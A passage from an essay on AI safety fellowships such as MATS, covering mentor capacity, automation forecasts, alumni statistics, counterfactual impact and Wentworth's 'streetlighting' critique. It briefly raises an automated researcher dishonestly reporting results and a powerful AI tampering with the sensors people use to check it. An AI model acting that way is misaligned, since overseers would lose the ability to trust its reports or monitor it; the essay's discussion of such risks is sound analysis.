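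But fellows with agents will also bring more results to the meeting. In an hour, a mentor can spend 20 minutes on each of three experiments, but only five on each of twelve. If the fellow can't tell which results are sound, the mentor has to check them all or accept some without checking.

Fellows may also get less help from one another. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software developers, respondents said that with AI they talked problems through with colleagues less, got less feedback on their code, and more often lost track of what the code was supposed to do. A fellow who asks an agent instead of a colleague won't hear that another fellow has already tried the idea.

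Automated research also makes it harder to judge how good a fellow is. Wu and colleagues found that predictions based on people's work with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. Mentors who write references face the same difficulty. According to Kidd, some companies now let candidates use AI in programming interviews because the job involves using it every day. That seems right, but a short test without AI would show whether the candidate could notice an agent's mistake.

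This matters more where managers already supervise many people. Kidd says some managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and one on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Meeting each of those 18 people for an hour a week would take almost half a 40-hour week. Such teams need new staff who can soon supervise others, and agents don't make those people easier to find.

### The argument from short forecasts

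OpenAI says that in September 2026 it reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A MATS fellow who finished in August 2026 and needed four years to become a mentor, as in the growth model above, would be ready in August 2030. If AI systems can do the research by March 2028, that is 29 months too late, and the hours spent training the fellow might have done more good elsewhere.

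The strength of this argument depends first on the forecast. Lermen (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. Lermen also warns readers to consider the context of public statements from AI companies. If Clark is right, the fellow has at most a 40% chance of becoming a mentor before that happens. In early 2026, Kidd said MATS was preparing for human-level AI in about 2033, with a 20% chance of it by 2028. On that forecast, the fellow's chance is between 50% and 80%.

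OpenAI's figures allow a rough check on its target. Between March and October, the odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks (successes per failure) rose from 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds kept multiplying at the same rate, they would reach about 11 by March 2028, a success rate of 92%. The same calculation gives 92% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam would consider this too optimistic, since he thinks forecasters have repeatedly overestimated progress on real work. But even these success rates would apply only to tasks that a person had chosen and that take up to a day.

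Choosing what to try has changed less. According to Infobae, the researchers who ran the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited all the ideas to people. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

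OpenAI also describes its automated researcher as a system that would work under human supervision, so reaching the target would still leave work for people who can judge research. That work is especially hard to give up in alignment, because the AI doing the research might itself be misaligned, and somebody has to be able to tell whether it is reporting its results honestly. The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that automation will make most research on AI capabilities ten times faster before it does the same for most safety research. Safety research would then need people for longer than capabilities research, even though it has fewer of them.

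The timing argument also leaves out the work fellows do before they become mentors. Kidd thinks much of the field is counting on AI to eventually do a large share of alignment research, and that progress now will make it easier to hand that work to AI. A fellow who finished in August 2026 has 19 months to contribute before March 2028.

### Whom to train, and in what

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides alignment research by how soon AI will be able to do it. Carrying out a specified experiment comes first, followed by open-ended work with known methods. Next is turning a vague worry into a precise question, such as defining "deceptive alignment" clearly enough that a test for it would measure the right thing. Deciding which research directions matter comes last. In March 2026, Africa expected the first kind to be almost fully automated within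 6 to 12 months, and advised against hiring or funding people mainly to do it. OpenAI's October figures suggest that this forecast was somewhat early, though the order may still be right.

Automated research complicates training because the skills AI will acquire last are also the ones people take longest to learn, and most people have learned them by running experiments first. Africa's advice to invest in researchers who already have good taste works for a funder who can find them, but it doesn't address how to develop more of them.

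If automated researchers are likely by 2028, programmes should favour people who can already judge research or will be able to within months. An experimental physicist or a senior engineer is a better choice than an equally clever second-year student. Both would need to learn to direct agents, catch their mistakes and write questions precise enough to hand over to them. Programmes may also have reason to train fewer researchers. Kairos and Constellation think AI may take over safety research sooner than most other work. They also think motivated juniors can learn to run programmes and organisations quickly enough to be useful even if powerful AI is less than three years away.

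The student may still be right to apply. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, argues that people should consider how much influence they have now as well as how soon AI might arrive. A senior official can do a lot this year, while a new graduate may reasonably prepare for slower progress. That is good advice for the graduate, but a mentor with room for one fellow has to compare the graduate with the other applicants.

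If automation takes until the mid-2030s or later, the greater danger is that employers stop training juniors too early. Each employer can save money by using agents for routine work and hiring people trained elsewhere. If most do this, the field will have too few senior researchers in the 2030s, and training more will take years. Fellowships would then have to provide the practice that juniors used to get in their first jobs, including some experiments that fellows run and debug themselves.

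Learning to check research is useful whichever forecast is right, so nobody has to commit to one. It is harder to decide how to spend mentors' time over the next two years. A mentor could spend most of it on projects that would be worth doing even if the fellow never went on to supervise anyone. If progress is slow, the fellow will still have had good training.

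## What happens to alumni, and how much a programme can claim

Training programmes usually judge themselves by how many of their alumni stay in the field. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and publishes a newer figure on its website. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of past participants from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and Pivotal.

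| Source | People covered | Share in the field | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 respondents, 46% of those asked | 78% | Work on alignment, by their own account |
| MATS website, 2026 | Alumni who graduated before 2026 | 75% | Work in alignment, transparency and security |
| Clay's dataset | 647 LinkedIn profiles | About 80% | Clay's own judgement |

All three figures are probably too high, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. MATS got 72 responses, a 46% response rate, so it must have surveyed about 157 people. Of those who answered, 56 (78%) worked on alignment. If none of the other 85 did, the true share was 36%. If they were half as likely as the respondents to work on it, the true share was 57%.

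Clay could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has left the field for banking may not mention it. The dataset has 218 people from MATS, which counted 446 fellows when it invited applications for summer 2026. The dataset also includes people who were still on a fellowship and hadn't had a chance to leave the field. Clay extracted the data partly with AI tools, had no formal definition of working in AI safety, and warned readers to treat the 80% as a rough indication.

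MATS doesn't explain which jobs count towards its 75% or how it found out about them. It earlier reported 80% for people who graduated before 2025. If the definition is the same and the older alumni have stayed in the field, the share of 2025 graduates in the field must be below 75%. Some of those working in the field may also have been on MATS's own extension until recently. A fellow who finished in August 2025 and took two six-month extensions would not have left until August 2026.

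The choice of definition can change the result a lot. MATS contacted the 36 fellows from its 2024 extension about five months after it ended, and 18 replied. Of these, 61% worked full time on AI safety, 22% did some work on it, and 17% (three people) had no job. MATS could have reported either 61% or 83%, depending on whether it counted people who did only some safety work. A third of the respondents were independent researchers, who often depend on short grants. Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding.

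Other programmes publish even less detail. Thomas-Walters found in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that LASR Labs gives its 90% figure only in recruitment posts. Talos, a European policy fellowship, gives its 70% figure in an appeal for donations, though it does include the counts (58 of 83 people). Even after generous corrections, probably more than half of MATS's alumni stay in the field for a while.

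### Papers and new organisations

Publications are easier to check. MATS credited its fellows with over 150 papers and 7,400 citations in its call for summer 2026 applicants, and with over 215 papers and 17,000 citations in its call for winter 2027. The number of fellows grew as fast as the number of papers, so there is still about one paper for every three fellows. The programme's h-index rose from 37 to 59, meaning that 59 papers now have at least 59 citations each. But old papers keep collecting citations, so an h-index can rise for years even if the newest fellows publish nothing good.

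Fellows also share the credit with their mentors, some of whom would have written a similar paper without them. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This combined figure is hard to use, because "possibly" could mean only a small chance. In the same survey, 10% said the programme led them to publish more than six months sooner, and 14% said one to six months sooner.

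Programmes also differ in what they count as a publication. According to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*, more than 80% of Anthropic's earlier fellows produced a paper or other public technical output, such as software.

MATS says that 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active, and that alumni have started more than 30 initiatives in all. These initiatives include Apollo Research and Timaeus, which studies how a model's internal structure develops during training. Apollo's co-founder Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus thought its research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later.

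Founders know their own history better than an outside evaluator does, so this is fairly good evidence, though in hindsight one event can easily seem decisive. One successful organisation can also matter more than dozens of individual careers, because it gives other people jobs. MATS's share of the credit is harder to settle. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* reports that former participants also listed Apollo among the projects they had worked on with people they met at the camp. Apollo may well have needed both programmes, but a funder who added up their claims would count it twice.

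The same problem affects individual careers. Clay found 13 people who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. These numbers are probably too low, since people often leave smaller programmes off their profiles. Anyone who did all four and then got a job could be counted as a success in each programme's results.

### What alumni say helped them

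MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. The results are provisional because they come from the anonymous collection of analyses of MATS's selection process. The analysis uses 106 of the 123 responses. The next table shows what alumni thought had helped them. The counts add up to more than 106, so some respondents must have named more than one thing.

| What helped | Times named |
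|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional contacts | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The anonymous analyst concluded that contacts and credentials matter most, even though respondents mentioned skills most often. The conclusion has some support, because a stronger CV and a reference together got 51 mentions, and both mainly help people show an employer what they can already do. But the analysis's figures for each round imply that 81% of respondents worked at a frontier AI company, which is hard to believe, and that 95% worked at an AI safety organisation. Successful people were also overrepresented among the respondents.

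A fellowship's effect on the field depends on whether it mainly trains people or mainly certifies them. Fellows who learn to design better experiments will do better research in any job, but if they only gain a better CV, they may get jobs that would otherwise have gone to people just as good. Certification is still useful to employers, who have little time to assess strangers.

A credential that helps someone get hired may not require a whole fellowship. A selective programme's name on a CV shows an employer that the programme accepted this person, which was true before the first day. A recommendation letter could give people on the waiting list some of the same benefit. A mentor's reference is different, because the mentor must see someone do research before writing a useful one.

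### What would have happened anyway

Counting the alumni who work in the field overstates a programme's effect if some of them would have entered it without the programme. MATS chooses people who already know a lot about AI safety and want to work on it, so many of them might have found another way in. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the most significant finding in MATS's report, because people with that much commitment are the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

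But committed people can still fail to find a mentor. Kidd points out that many rejected applicants are very capable researchers or engineers who can't find anything better than MATS. Kidd thinks that without such programmes, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city with many researchers and hope that one of them answered their emails. Some would succeed, but there is disagreement about how many, which data on the careers of rejected applicants would help to settle.

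Kidd also says that MATS mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers quickly, and doesn't claim that all of them would otherwise have stayed out. That is a reasonable goal, but judging whether MATS meets it requires separate evidence. A figure of 75% doesn't show whether a fellow started work a month or two years sooner.

A programme can also help someone get a job without adding anybody to the field, if the employer would otherwise have hired an equally good person. This is a real possibility when a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes she checked had published anything on this. The closest evidence came from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases where an organisation hired a candidate it hadn't otherwise been considering.

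### How to measure the effect

One way to estimate a programme's effect is a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who scored just above the admission cut-off with those just below it. Researchers record which applicants work in the field some time later. The share who do will probably rise gradually with score, because stronger applicants do better with or without the programme. If the share jumps at the cut-off, the programme is the likely cause, since applicants just above and just below it are otherwise nearly the same.

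Thomas-Walters proposes checking which applicants work full time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Most of this is visible on LinkedIn, so nobody would have to answer a survey. Programmes already have the applicants' scores, but would need consent or a documented legal justification to use them for this purpose. To rule out choices that make its results look better, a programme should publish its definitions beforehand, and whoever classifies the careers shouldn't know who was admitted.

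The method assumes that scores near the cut-off are mostly noise, and some evidence supports this. Thomas-Walters cites a comparison in which a senior researcher judged how promising 60 junior researchers were, then rated them again some time later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically moved by 1.4 points out of ten. Of the two who did best, one had at first seemed only somewhat above average and the other below average.

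Small groups are a bigger obstacle. ARENA takes about 30 people at a time and LASR 12 to 16, so each has only a handful of applicants near its cut-off. Thomas-Walters suggests that programmes combine their data. MATS has more applicants, but no single score decides admission. It could still compare the last people to get an offer with those on the waiting list.

A lottery near the cut-off would give clearer evidence. In summer 2026, MATS could have made offers to the strongest 66 of the 189 people whom streams ranked, and drawn lots among the remaining 123 for the other 60 places. Every winner would still have been someone a mentor wanted. If 75% of the winners and 50% of the losers later worked in the field, the estimated effect would be 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points. An effect of 10 points would be much harder to detect, because even after three such rounds,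 with about 180 people on each side, the margin would be more than 9 points.

Kidd doubts that this would be worth doing. Kidd argues that every round matters because AI may be only a few years from matching human abilities, and that even slightly weaker fellows could waste the best mentors' time. The results would also take a year or two. But these are objections to a lottery, and a study of past applicants would not take a place away from anyone. Even a lottery would do little harm if rankings near the cut-off are mostly noise.

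Neither method would measure the effect on the best applicants, who would get in anyway. Some programme organisers think that two or three exceptional participants produce most of the value. Those participants might benefit the most from a good mentor, or they might have managed without one. The effect near the cut-off is still more useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places.

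None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters' audit had published either kind of comparison. ML4Good, which the audit did not cover, plans to follow up rejected applicants from its next round. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never released the results, so the main funder may know more than the public does.

### The cost of one more researcher

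An illustrative example shows how much depends on the missing comparison. Suppose a fellowship takes 100 people at $60,000 each, or $6 million in total. This is not extravagant, since MATS advertises a stipend and computing budget worth $43,200 before housing, meals and staff. Suppose also that 75 of the 100 later work in the field. Then

cost per additional researcher = $6 million ÷ (75 − number who would have entered anyway)

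| Would have entered anyway | Additional researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | $133,000 |
| 50 | 25 | $240,000 |
| 65 | 10 | $600,000 |
| 70 | 5 | $1,200,000 |

All four programmes would advertise the same 75%, although the last is nine times as expensive as the first. Small errors in counting alumni also change the cost per additional researcher. If only 65 people were really in the field and 50 would have entered anyway, each additional researcher would cost $400,000 instead of $240,000. If equally good outsiders would have filled half of the 25 additional jobs, the cost would double from $240,000 to $480,000.

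These figures leave out the benefit of starting sooner. Suppose the 50 who would have entered anyway start six months earlier, which adds 25 years of work. If the 25 additional researchers have ten-year careers, they add 250 years, so the earlier start makes up 9% of the total. If only the next two years matter, the additional researchers add 50 years, and the earlier start makes up a third. If, over those same two years, 65 of the 75 would have entered anyway and only 10 are additional, the earlier start makes up more than 60%. MATS's emphasis on speed therefore makes most sense if powerful AI is close and most of its fellows would have joined the field anyway.

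### The Center for AI Safety's model

The most detailed public attempt to compare programmes by cost is *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work is on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them.

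The model converts every other kind of research into this unit. A professor's year counts ten times as much as a research scientist's, and an engineer's or PhD student's counts a tenth as much. For each participant, the model adds up the research expected over the next 60 years:

QARYs = researcher type × ability × sum over the years of (time worked × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still being in AI)

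A programme's benefit is the number of quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) produced with it minus the number produced without it. In the Center's simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working for 58 years. They would work on adversarial robustness with the programme and on something irrelevant to safety without it. Each participant adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

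The Center then applied the model to four real or typical programmes, adding assumptions in stages. One of them, the Atlas Fellowship, was a ten-day programme for high-school students that also gave them scholarships. The table shows QARYs per million dollars after each stage.

| Programme | Cost | Number of students only | + career chances | + ability and relevance | + productivity, leaving AI and time discount |
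|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

For comparison, the Center estimated 170 QARYs per million dollars for paying an exceptional scientist to switch to a relevant topic for a year, and 35 for paying an exceptional PhD student to do so for five years. Student groups and stipends therefore look competitive with paying researchers directly, while the other two don't.

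Relevance has the largest effect. The Center considers research on trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off in a model) ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. Experts disagree about such weights, and the Center acknowledges that switching from one plausible view to another could change a programme's result by a factor of a thousand. Someone who rates research topics differently therefore can't use the estimate to judge whether a programme is worth its cost.

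The time discount also matters a great deal. In the model, research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today, because early work can shape a field while it is still small. Research done eight years from now is worth about a sixth as much, which lowers the estimated value of any programme for students. Other discount rates mostly leave the programmes in the same order, except for the student group, which includes PhD students who will start work sooner. That group comes first if the discount is very high and joint last if it is very low.

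The model doesn't remove the need for a comparison group either, because its users have to guess what participants would have done without the programme. In the simple example, if half the students would have chosen a relevant topic anyway, the result falls from 58 QARYs per million dollars to 29. The Center got most of its inputs from practitioners and its own staff, who often gave them only a moment's thought, and the Atlas organisers were too busy to check theirs. The Center offered the model as a way to make disagreements explicit, and the model is more useful for that than for ranking programmes.

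The time discount can still help compare costs in the fellowship example. At 20% a year, a career that never ends is worth five years of research today (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). An additional researcher who costs $240,000 to train therefore costs $48,000 per discounted year, and one who costs $600,000 to train costs $120,000. Arb Research estimated from one fund's grants that supporting an existing researcher costs about $80,000 a year. Training would then be the better use of money if fewer than 60 of the 100 fellows would have entered the field anyway, as long as someone else pays the fellows' salaries afterwards.

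## How rapid growth affects the choice and quality of research

Training another researcher helps only if they do useful work. John Wentworth, a theorist who has mentored at MATS, thinks most of the field's researchers don't. He argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that they work on problems they can make progress on rather than those that must be solved for humanity to survive advanced AI. He calls this "streetlighting", after the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see better there.

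Wentworth assumes that most alignment research misses the point, and links to other writing for the evidence. He tries to explain how a field full of intelligent people could end up this way. He admits that the same process would push people towards easy problems even if those were the right ones, so a reader can accept his explanation without sharing his opinion of the research.

### How easy problems win

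Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who join a programme such as MATS or AI Safety Camp. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is so hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob has some small results, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him because they can see his results but can't easily measure whether he has made humanity safer.

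A hypothetical example illustrates how strong this effect could be. In one year, 100 newcomers start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. Each year, 20% of those on hard problems and 70% of those on easy ones have results to show, and everyone else leaves or changes subject.

| | On hard problems | On easy problems | Share on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After one year | 20 | 70 | 22% |
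| After two years | 4 | 49 | 8% |

This calculation leaves out the importance of the problems, and its result doesn't require anyone to be foolish or dishonest. The shares would also be the same with 2,000 newcomers, so slower recruitment alone wouldn't stop the drift. But fast growth probably makes it worse. A field that needs many new mentors quickly will take them from the people who lasted the first two years, and these mentors will offer projects like their own. Funders with more applicants also have less time to look beyond a list of papers.

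Wentworth thinks people avoid hard problems even before anyone selects them. His third character, Carol, notices that a powerful AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She may then tell herself that the easier version is useful progress, or that future AI will solve the rest. He sees a similar temptation in companies, where a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI first will prefer a theory of safety that allows racing over one that rules it out.

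*Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor's case for a research group whose work ranges from decision theory to legal liability, gives some support to the claim about funders. It says the main funders of technical AI safety have moved towards applied research. This is one donor's impression, and the funders might have moved because they thought applied research was better.

### Whom Wentworth would recruit

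Wentworth mainly blames university effective altruism groups, which he believes brought most people into alignment. Their members are mostly ordinary science and engineering students, and he thinks they don't know enough to start on the hard problems. He would look for people at about the level of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard problems can usually see immediately where to start. He has tried training people without this background and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would also like the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, and gives the ILIAD conference as an example.

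When readers questioned this, he explained that he cared less about raw intelligence than about how much applied mathematics physicists know. People usually start on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles a familiar one and borrowing the tools that worked there. He thought anyone who stayed motivated could learn most of this mathematics through self-study.

One reader thought the rare qualities were creativity, careful judgement and a willingness to stay confused for a long time. Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. If the first reader is right, physics departments aren't especially likely to have the right people, and a fellowship that expects a paper may turn them away. Another reader wanted to believe this but had seen little convincing work from people who had these qualities but weren't also visibly very clever. Either way, funders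 have to distinguish people who are thinking patiently from people who are stuck, and the two look much the same after two years without results.

A physics doctoral student read the essay and wanted to help, but the only way in they knew of was MATS, which they thought would probably lead them into streetlighting. That student would have more choice now, because Iliad runs fellowships for people who are strong in mathematics, and Anthropic and MATS have both opened residencies for experienced researchers from other fields. The field now does part of what Wentworth advised, although Anthropic's residents work on problems its own staff have outlined, which may not be what he had in mind.

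### The case for problems people can make progress on

Several replies to Wentworth defended empirical work. One commenter compared him to the language and vision researchers who insisted that neural networks only imitated understanding and that progress with them wasn't progress towards real intelligence. Those researchers turned out to be largely wrong. Wentworth answered that he expects most work in any field to be poor, but he worries that in alignment the poor work is also the most imitated. He judges a result by whether it will still be relevant once the rest of the problem has changed.

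He made an exception for interpretability, which he thought could plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. The exception is large because interpretability is one of the most popular subjects in the field, and it means his complaint is partly that the field has too little time.

Another reader objected to the example of Alice and Bob. The known arguments against debate show that it could fail in the worst case, but nobody has proved that it must fail. Alice may have been right to stop, or she may have given up at the first serious obstacle, and we can't tell which from her few months of work.

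Experiments also correct serious mistakes that people might never notice if they reasoned about future AI for years without testing anything. One of ILIAD's organisers, who wants more theoretical research, still found Wentworth's blanket dismissal silly, and pointed out that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour probably influence policy much more than long conceptual essays do. Anthropic's subliminal learning project shows that a fellowship can produce a concrete result that AI developers can use.

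A competing explanation for why so few people work on theory is that MIRI promoted agent foundations for years and then more or less declared defeat, and many people concluded that nothing of that kind could work. People probably left both for this reason and because they had nothing to show, as in Wentworth's model.

These replies don't refute a more modest version of Wentworth's argument. One theorist agreed that empirical work is valuable, but thought that so many people now do it that the next researcher would help more with theory. This version is more convincing because it doesn't assume that anyone's work is worthless, though it still depends on having people who can do the theory and funders who can recognise them.

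### An earlier letter to MATS

An open letter to MATS's organisers had raised a related problem before the summer 2023 round. Its author argued that independent alignment researchers have to be exceptionally good at philosophy of science, because the field has no agreed theory or methods. Doctoral students can pick up good judgement from supervisors over several years, but MATS fellows have only months. The author had looked through the previous round's seminars and found almost nothing on how to choose a research strategy, apart from a debate about how much to invest in interpretability. The author also criticised people who run interpretability experiments without a theory to test.

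MATS replied that it had run several workshops on research strategy in the same round, that staff had helped fellows with it individually, and that it planned more for the summer. It said it tried to teach broad knowledge, depth in one area and originality. It also described its research agendas as a diverse portfolio, with different agendas likely to be useful in different futures. The letter's author accepted that MATS was already doing most of what they had asked for, though this hadn't been visible from outside.

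The letter's author and the MATS director who replied still disagreed about originality. The author thought the field had little need for new approaches to alignment and should properly develop perhaps five to seven existing ones. The director saw some chance that the field would need radically new approaches, but this was a personal view, and MATS itself did not aim to maximise originality. The letter's author and Wentworth both complained about how newcomers choose problems, but the letter's author would have sent more people into existing agendas, while Wentworth would send many of them elsewhere.

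Fellows often took small interpretability projects from a list of open problems by Neel Nanda. Another reader of the letter defended these projects as practice, since students in older sciences also spend years on exercises that no serious researcher would bother with. That is a good defence if people later move on to harder problems, but Bob may never move on if his early results persuade him and his funders that he should continue.

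MATS still supports neglected work. It has had an agent foundations stream and has placed fellows with theorists at the Alignment Research Center. But its mentors decide which projects to offer, so its portfolio depends on who they are and how many fellows each takes. By one estimate, more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work. A programme that recruits its mentors from this field will find it hard to offer a very different mix of projects.

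### What a fellow can attempt

Most fellowships expect fellows to produce some output by the end. OpenAI requires this of its safety fellows and, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), prefers empirically grounded work. Anthropic's fellows spend four months on what Business Today describes as publishable research or practical technical outputs. MATS has used the plan that fellows write halfway through to help decide who gets an extension.

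A fellow with about nine weeks for research therefore has good reason to choose a project that will produce a result early. The next table compares two hypothetical projects, with the value of a modest paper set at 1.

| Project | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ambitious | 10% | 20 | 2.0 |

The ambitious project is worth, on average, two and a half times as much to the field, but nine times out of ten the fellow will finish with nothing to show an employer. A programme can bear this risk much better than a fellow can. If 100 fellows chose ambitious projects, about ten would succeed, and those ten results would be worth more than the 80 modest papers the fellows would otherwise have produced.

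Programmes, and mentors writing references, could make the risk easier to take by giving credit for a clear account of why an attempt failed. But if the ambitious project's chance of success were 3% rather than 10%, its expected value would be only 0.6, and the fellow should choose the safe project. Even an experienced mentor probably can't tell a 3% chance from a 10% one, so encouraging everyone to be ambitious could easily waste a lot of work.

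Some problems also need more time than any fellowship gives. A MATS fellow who takes both six-month extensions has about 15 months in all, but has to justify continuing along the way. The new MATS residency lasts up to two years, which is better for difficult work as long as residents don't have to show a result at every regular review.

Deadlines also do some good. Wentworth's own fellows at MATS might have taken longer to drop their first project if they had had a year.

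A weak first project has still served its purpose if it teaches a beginner to do research, so it would be unfair to judge every first project by what it adds to the field. A former participant in AI Safety Camp, quoted in *this might be the last ai safety camp*, thought its projects were of lower quality than those of a programme like MATS, but saw the camp more as early education. The danger is that funders and employers will treat the easiest kind of beginner's project as a model for the field.

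### Counting projects and papers

Data on what people work on can be used to test part of Wentworth's argument. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Garg collected the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had listed publicly, and labelled each with its research themes. Garg treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what will matter, and uses the themes together to show which research the field is steering new researchers towards.

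A count like this shows what programmes offer to newcomers, which is where Alice and Bob start. It is less useful for measuring how much work goes into each theme, because a MATS stream may have several full-time fellows while a SPAR project may have one person working ten hours a week. Garg's labels also can't show whether a theme is popular because it is important or because it is easy. To see the drift that Wentworth describes, somebody would have to repeat the count for several years and track which fellows changed subject and which left.

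A project funded by a BlueDot grant used a language model to review the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers.

| Year | Safety papers | Safety's share of all papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
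| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The yearly number of safety papers rose 111-fold, even though the 2026 figure covers only two of the three conferences. The total number of papers at the conferences rose more than fourfold, and safety's share rose 25-fold. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers rose more than 15-fold, while McAleese's count of technical AI safety staff only doubled.

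Much of the difference comes from people outside the organisations he counted. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available (16%) had one. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the links, which hardly changes the result.

This counts against Wentworth's explanation. If five out of six safety papers at these conferences come from people with no visible connection to the field's programmes or funders, student groups and fellowships can't have done much to select those people. The same drift could happen in universities and at conferences, because departments and reviewers also reward visible results, but changing whom MATS recruits would do little about it.

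The subjects of the papers fit his description better. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Agent foundations has 27, just over 1%. But the same classification found only nine papers on control and five on deliberately flawed models, although the field's programmes and companies are actively working on both. A lot of safety research appears in reports, workshop papers and forum posts and never reaches these conferences. Agent foundations' true share could therefore be well above 1%, though it is probably still small.

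None of this measures quality. The conferences have kept accepting 20 to 30% of submissions, so they apparently haven't let safety papers in by lowering their standards overall. But reviewers judge whether a paper is good machine learning, not whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. The people who built the dataset wanted to score papers on that too, but found that language models were bad at it and that human judges sometimes contradicted one another.

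The history of interpretability shows that a large number of papers is weak evidence of progress. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the excitement in 2023, when researchers found that certain combinations of neurons seemed to represent concepts. Tens of millions of dollars in funding followed. By 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on simplified models were failing on real ones, and different teams mapping the same model got different results. Attempts to use the maps for practical tasks such as lie detection mostly did no better than simpler methods. Excitement about the subject has since returned. Researchers kept publishing throughout, so a count of papers would not show the setback.

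### Larger fields and older ones

Growth might also slow a field down by leaving its members with too much to read. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans tested this with citation data from many subjects. They found that when a field publishes more papers a year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already famous. The list of the most cited papers changes less, and new papers become less likely to reach it or to displace earlier work. Chu and Evans suggest that busy readers and reviewers rely on familiar work, and that new ideas compete with so many others that few can gain attention gradually.

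Alignment is much smaller than the fields where growth has caused the most concern. In electrical engineering, for example, the most cited 1% of papers received about 9% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and about 17% when it published 100,000. Two conferences in 2026 had a total of 999 safety papers. A keen reader could still look at every abstract, though not every paper, and the field is too young to have had the same classic papers for decades.

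However, many safety researchers also have to follow machine learning in general, which does publish on that scale, and their papers compete with thousands of others for the same reviewers and readers. The result may therefore apply to safety work within machine learning, but much less to a small theoretical community with its own conference.

In a forum debate years ago, when the technical field had perhaps 150 full-time researchers, one participant said that new research groups were appearing everywhere but that almost all their agendas were at least five years old. He expected larger groups to become more conformist. His opponent replied that more people would try more ideas, just as cities produce more innovation than small towns. The first participant answered that alignment lacks the measure of success that start-ups eventually have in money, so newcomers may all chase the same poor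 substitute.

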